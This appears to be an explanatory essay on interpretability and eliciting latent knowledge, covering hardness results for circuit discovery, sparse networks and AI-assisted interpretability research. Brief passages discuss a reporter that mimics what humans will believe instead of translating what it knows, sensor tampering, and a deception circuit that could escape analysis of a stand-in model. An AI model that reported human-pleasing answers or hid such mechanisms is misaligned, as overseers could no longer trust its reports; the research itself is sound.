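| Proposal | Counterexample | Source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise reporters that use results the predictor computes late | Tampering can settle what people will believe before the theft takes place | Cost: simulation can finish first |
| Penalise reporters that are easy to adapt for predicting human behaviour | A human simulator with its workings scrambled | Cost: the scrambled simulator may still be cheaper than translation |
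| Compress the predictor's state, keeping only what the answers need | A compressor that stores the answers people would give | Cost, if a computer can find that compression quickly |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A predictor that gains a second, unrelated way of modelling the world | Cost: simulating a person may take less than translating the new model |
| Require similar answers when the predictor's states are similar | A predictor that stores sentences, where adding "not" reverses the meaning | Underspecification: similar states need not mean similar situations |

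These hypothetical counterexamples refute any claim that a penalty always works, but they don't show how often translation is harder than simulation in trained networks.

### Concepts without an exact match

Researchers looking for a circuit can compare it with the network's own behaviour, and those fitting an alignment map have written the target algorithm themselves. In ontology identification, the target is a concept in people's heads. If we could write that concept as a program, checking that a proposed translation is correct in every case would be coNP-hard in general, as it is for a map between two causal models. We usually can't, so people have to supply examples, and they can only do that for situations they understand.

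Sometimes there is no right answer about how to translate a system's concepts into human ones. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. Someone who had never heard of neutrons would have no view on whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee counts as a person, where the answer depends on what we value as well as on the facts. Even an agent with unlimited computing power would need someone to decide whether the carbon-14 crystal counts as diamond.

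Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside and ask only for answers that are clearly right or wrong. That still leaves concepts that are useful but mistaken. Suppose people believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air. If ten guests catch a virus at a party, the best translation is that miasma was present, because people have been using the word for outbreaks like this one. If someone poisoned all ten, people might still blame miasma, but they would be wrong even by the standards of their own concept. A translator therefore has to match a word to the pattern people use it for, even when nothing in the world fits its definition.

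### Would shared concepts make the search easier?

If a person's concept is a natural latent, an AI system that makes the same predictions and explains the same correlation must have a variable that determines the concept. But Wentworth and Lorell note that the person and the AI system would still have to work out which words refer to which latents, and over which parts of the world.

The choice of parts matters in the vault. Suppose the parts are the feeds from two cameras. Any variable computed from either feed alone has the same value whether the cameras show a real diamond or a perfect fake. We could therefore use a natural latent over the feeds to learn what the cameras show, but not whether the diamond is there. To learn that, we would need to choose parts of the room itself, and the predictor may not divide the room into the same parts as people do.

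There is still a good case for expecting shared concepts. Wentworth and Lorell argue that because babies learn new words from a handful of examples, they must narrow down the possible meanings almost completely before they hear the word. Researchers have also found many recognisable concepts in neural networks, and different networks often represent things in similar ways. If the predictor already has a variable for the diamond, the search could be short. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no examples can pick out one variable from a million, since each halves the list, whereas learning an arbitrary function of twenty binary variables would take about a million examples.

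Current networks may share our concepts because they learn from photographs and text that people produced. Systems that learn mainly from scientific instruments or their own experiments might not share them. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that forecasts social change from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes.

Shared concepts could also make the wrong answer easier to find. A system that predicts human behaviour well probably has a variable for what people will believe about the diamond. That variable would also be on the list of a million, and it would fit every example that people had labelled correctly. Familiar concepts therefore make both reporters easier to find, but we would still need a way to choose between them.

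*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes one attempt to make that choice. The method trains a language model on feedback of varying quality and tells the model how good the oversight is, in the hope that it can later answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea among the prize entries and objected that the model may behave badly when told of a level of oversight that could never have occurred in training.

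Another experiment measured how much of a model's internal state reaches its answers. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers inserted one of nine concepts into a model's activations and asked the model to pick it from a list. With the best prompt, the model's choices conveyed 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits. It identified "programming" 99.9 percent of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread". The experiment didn't measure how much computation a full translation would take. The Game of Life example does compare the computation needed for translation and simulation, but only in an invented world.

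## Do worst-case results apply to networks that were trained?

Every hardness proof so far uses a system that someone designed to be difficult. Neither the network of friendships nor the network with a logical formula hidden behind the two-pairs task came from training, so the proofs don't show how hard it is to explain the networks people train.

Adolfi and colleagues concede that trained networks might have internal structure, such as redundancy, that makes circuits easy to find. They think the evidence is against this, because automated methods often return circuits that are too large, fail on new inputs or vary widely with the task and the settings. They also cite the general limit, described earlier, on heuristics, which are methods that often work but aren't guaranteed to. That limit rules out only methods with very few failures, so a heuristic could still succeed on every network that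 anyone trains.

The poor experimental results are ambiguous. A method may return a bad circuit because good ones are hard to find, because it saw too few inputs, or because the network has no small circuit for that behaviour. A slower search would help only if good circuits existed. In some of the small networks trained on digits that Hadad and colleagues studied, a slower search found no smaller circuit than a single pass did.

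### Solvers and training runs

SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete, yet modern solvers routinely handle SAT formulas with millions of variables that come from checking computer chips. Many of the same solvers stall on a much smaller, obviously false formula stating that thirty pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only twenty-nine holes. Structure matters more than size. Engineers build chips from modules that interact in limited ways, whereas in an ordinary trained network, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. The verifiers that Hadad and colleagues used do similar work to SAT solvers, and they were slow even on a network of 34 neurons. The success of SAT solvers is a good reason not to assume that NP-hard problems are intractable in practice, but trained networks may lack the structure that makes the chip formulas manageable.

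Gradient descent finds a network in a feasible number of small steps, using data full of regularities, but this doesn't guarantee that we can find an explanation with similar effort. Multiplying two large primes is quick, for example, but factoring the product seems to be hard. Similarly, a town can add streets one at a time with hardly any planning, and the shortest route through all its junctions can still be very hard to find. Training has to find weights that work, but it doesn't have to find the smallest circuit among them or prove anything about inputs outside the data.

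The argument is stronger when it is about what training would produce. Gradient descent generally changes weights in ways that reduce the error on the training data. A complicated formula that never affects the output on that data doesn't reduce the error, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce the network in the SAT proof. Someone who controls the training could still hide such a formula on purpose, and cryptography suggests they could hide it well. Ordinary data may also require complicated computations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* raises the possibility that more capable language models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", in which case there would be no short explanation to find.

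### How causal discovery escaped a hardness proof

Researchers in causal discovery faced a similar problem, and they got past it by changing the question.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows point to each variable from the variables its probabilities depend on, without forming a loop. The more arrows it has, the more numbers we need to specify the probabilities. In 2004, Chickering, Heckerman and Meek proved that finding the smallest network for a given distribution is NP-hard. The problem stays hard even if each variable has at most three incoming arrows, and even if we can instantly learn whether any two variables are independent given any others.

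The proof, as Claassen and colleagues explain it, starts from a different problem, which is to find the fewest arrows we can remove from a set of one-way arrows so that no loops remain. The proof replaces each arrow with a small group of variables, two of which, C and F, share a hidden cause. A Bayesian network of the visible variables can't include the hidden cause, so it needs an arrow between C and F instead. One direction requires 16 numbers and the other requires 18. The 16-number direction also completes a path along the original arrow, so if every group in a loop used it, the Bayesian network would contain a loop, which is forbidden. At least one group in each loop must therefore use the 18-number direction. The smallest Bayesian network uses that direction in as few groups as possible, and those groups correspond to the arrows to remove.

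Causal discovery uses a richer diagram, in which a double-headed arrow can stand for a hidden common cause. Drawing one between C and F takes only 12 numbers and never creates a loop, so every group uses the double-headed arrow. The hardness proof then no longer works, because you can't tell from the finished diagram which of the original arrows to remove.

That alone doesn't give a fast algorithm. The standard method begins by connecting every pair of variables, then removes a connection if the pair is independent given some set of neighbouring variables. With N variables, each with at most k neighbours, this takes around Nᵏ⁺² tests. Hidden causes make the problem harder, because two variables may be independent only given a set that includes a variable next to neither of them. The older method dealt with this by searching through sets of variables from anywhere in the diagram, which could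 take around 2ᴺ tests.

Claassen and colleagues proved that the missing variables always appear in the separating sets of other pairs. For each pair, their algorithm picks up to k neighbours of each variable and adds the variables that earlier results indicate. There are about N²ᵏ ways to pick the neighbours, up to N² pairs to examine, and up to N² rounds of re-examining them, so the algorithm needs at most around N²⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾ tests.

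For 100 variables with at most three neighbours each, that bound is 10²⁰ and 2ᴺ is about 10³⁰, both too large to be practical. In practice, most connections disappear early, and the algorithm typically has about 2²ᵏ = 64 combinations of neighbours to try for a pair instead of 10¹². The exponent also grows with k, so the problem is polynomial for each fixed k, but this result doesn't show that it is fixed-parameter tractable. The guarantee also assumes that the independence tests are always right, which they aren't with limited data.

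Limiting the number of neighbours was not enough by itself, because finding the smallest Bayesian network is still hard under that limit. The diagram also had to be able to represent the structure that was really there. It marks the end of an arrow as undecided when the evidence can't settle it, so the algorithm never has to choose among models that fit equally well.

### What could stay small in a neural network?

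Adolfi and colleagues did not consider the number of connections per neuron, an obvious candidate that would have made a difference to their proof. If nobody in the friendship network has more than ten friends, we can find the largest group of mutual friends by taking each person in turn and trying all 1,024 subsets of their friends. This takes about a million trials for a thousand people.

Having few connections would not make every question easy, though. We can rebuild any Boolean circuit from gates with at most two wires in and two out, without making it much larger. A sparsely connected network can therefore contain an arbitrary logical formula, so checking whether a claim holds for every input is still coNP-hard. A useful parameter would probably also have to limit how tangled the connections are, as in the tree-like systems where Simas found a fast check.

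Researchers could also look for the components that all faithful circuits share, rather than the smallest faithful circuit. If adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, finding them takes one test per component, because a component is in every faithful circuit exactly when deleting it alone from the full network leaves an unfaithful circuit.

### Training networks to be sparse

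Developers can also choose to limit the connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models that OpenAI researchers trained on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. A sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model, one with nearly all its weights nonzero, that predicted code equally well.

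The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections, and its main components have only 41 connections to anything in the network, so a person could trace them all. A circuit that counts brackets was harder to isolate, since its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. But the researchers understood it well enough to predict a mistake. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Both this model and dense models of similar ability made that mistake.

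Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. The researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect the method to reach the efficiency of dense networks.

The smaller circuits may also be less faithful than they look. *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison on three language tasks and again found smaller circuits in sparse models, clearly on two tasks and less so on the third. Drori then tried the pruning method on a nonsense task, where the model should continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 components that did this with over 95 percent accuracy, although the model had never learned such a rule. The corresponding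 task with "he" and "she" took about 10 components.

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. All the examples used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many of the pruned circuits did this, and they failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81 percent of those sentences. Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. These failures mean that finding a small circuit quickly is weak evidence that a trained network has helpful structure, unless someone also checks that the network uses the circuit.

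Making a network's activity sparse seems to have smaller drawbacks than making its weights sparse. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each multi-layer perceptron to be active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron, then used it to predict which new passages would activate that neuron. Its predictions were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons in the sparse model gave the predicted word at least 95 percent of its usual probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. The sparse model needed perceptrons eight times as wide as the dense model's. Each circuit also covers only a single prompt, and claims about a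 single prompt are the easiest kind to satisfy.

It may even be possible to add sparsity after training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a procedure that makes a trained model's attention sparse while preserving its original loss, and reports circuits orders of magnitude smaller than those in dense models.

### One behaviour, several circuits

If a task had one small circuit, we would expect different sets of examples to lead to the same circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this with variants of four standard tasks in three models. For each of 136 pairs of variants, they checked whether the circuit found on one variant worked about as well on the other as that other variant's own circuit. It did in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in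 neither for 7. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about a box. In a model with seven billion parameters, the circuit found from questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions (a score of 1 matches the full model) but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

A good score doesn't guarantee a single mechanism, either. When Rai and colleagues mixed the box questions with sums, they got one circuit that scored 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found from sums alone scored −0.17 on boxes. Most of the mixed circuit's connections came from the circuits for the separate tasks.

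On the other hand, different circuits can do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five models, changing only how common the copied words were. The circuits differed, even between runs on equally common words, but they worked across the whole range of words. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by the circuits for most word groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. These results don't conflict with those of Rai and colleagues, who changed the form or difficulty of the question as well as its words.

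The most extreme case is in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, where Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that choose the right name in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. The search penalized reusing connections. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose correctly every time and shared only 96 connections. But removing either one leaves over 90 percent of the other in place, and the remaining network is then right only about 46 percent of the time, so the other circuit doesn't simply take over. It may work only when most of the network is switched off, and Drori's nonsense task is a warning that pruning can produce such circuits.

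If the alternatives are real, they are the redundancy that Adolfi and colleagues said might help, because a search is more likely to succeed when there are many faithful circuits to find. It would still be hard to find the smallest one or identify the one the network uses. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that no circuit can explain and control a model's behaviour on a whole task, because different phrasings activate different circuits. The full network always does both, so the claim makes sense only for circuits small enough to be useful. Even then, a separate small circuit for each common phrasing might be enough for many purposes.

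### AI systems as researchers

AI systems can now do some of this work, including proposing and testing explanations. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used a language model to explain single weights. For each weight, they found the passages where deleting it most changed the network's predictions. The language model then wrote up to 100 short programs to predict where the weight matters. The researchers tested each program by deleting the weight everywhere except where the program predicted it mattered. For a program to pass, keeping the weight only in those places had to recover at least three-quarters of the lost performance, and keeping it only in the other places had to recover no more than a quarter.

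On new text, the explanations held up reliably for 15 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6 percent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models. Sparse training therefore made a large difference, but most nonzero weights remained unexplained even in the sparse models. Trying more than about 100 programs per weight hardly helped.

The work in this method grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a thousand times the compute covers about a thousand times as many weights. The method avoids an exponential search because it doesn't examine how weights work in combination. For a search that takes 2ⁿ steps, a million times the compute adds only about 20 components. Hardness theorems apply to AI systems like any other program, so an AI system could run the same search faster, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially.

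A system that guesses well could do better than the worst case on trained networks. If a circuit has to match the network only on a list of inputs, checking a guess takes little compute, so such a system can skip most of the search. For claims about every input, checking a guess is still coNP-hard in general, even when the guess is correct. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), which describes an AI agent that looks for features and explains them, notes that explanations can be brittle and that "verification remains expensive".

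AI systems might also find better algorithms, or discover which quantities stay small in trained networks. Either could change the exponent for those networks, as the work of Claassen and colleagues did for sparse causal models. The 2026 results described here include no such discovery. They mostly show AI systems doing more of the guessing and testing that people already did.

Barez and colleagues treat the present limits of mechanistic interpretability as open problems. Current methods, they report, leave many behaviours partly unexplained and are hard to scale to the most advanced models, but they see promise in designing models to be readable, which could reduce the need for resource-intensive analysis after training. Their view is compatible with the theorems, which concern exact answers in the worst case. However, some newer designs make the search harder. Many recent models have layers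 divided into "experts", with only a few active at a time. If a layer uses 8 of 256 experts, there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ possible selections, and changing an activation in one layer can change the selection in later ones. Barez and colleagues also warn against relying on a more readable stand-in for a model. The original may have a circuit for deception even if researchers find none in the stand-in.
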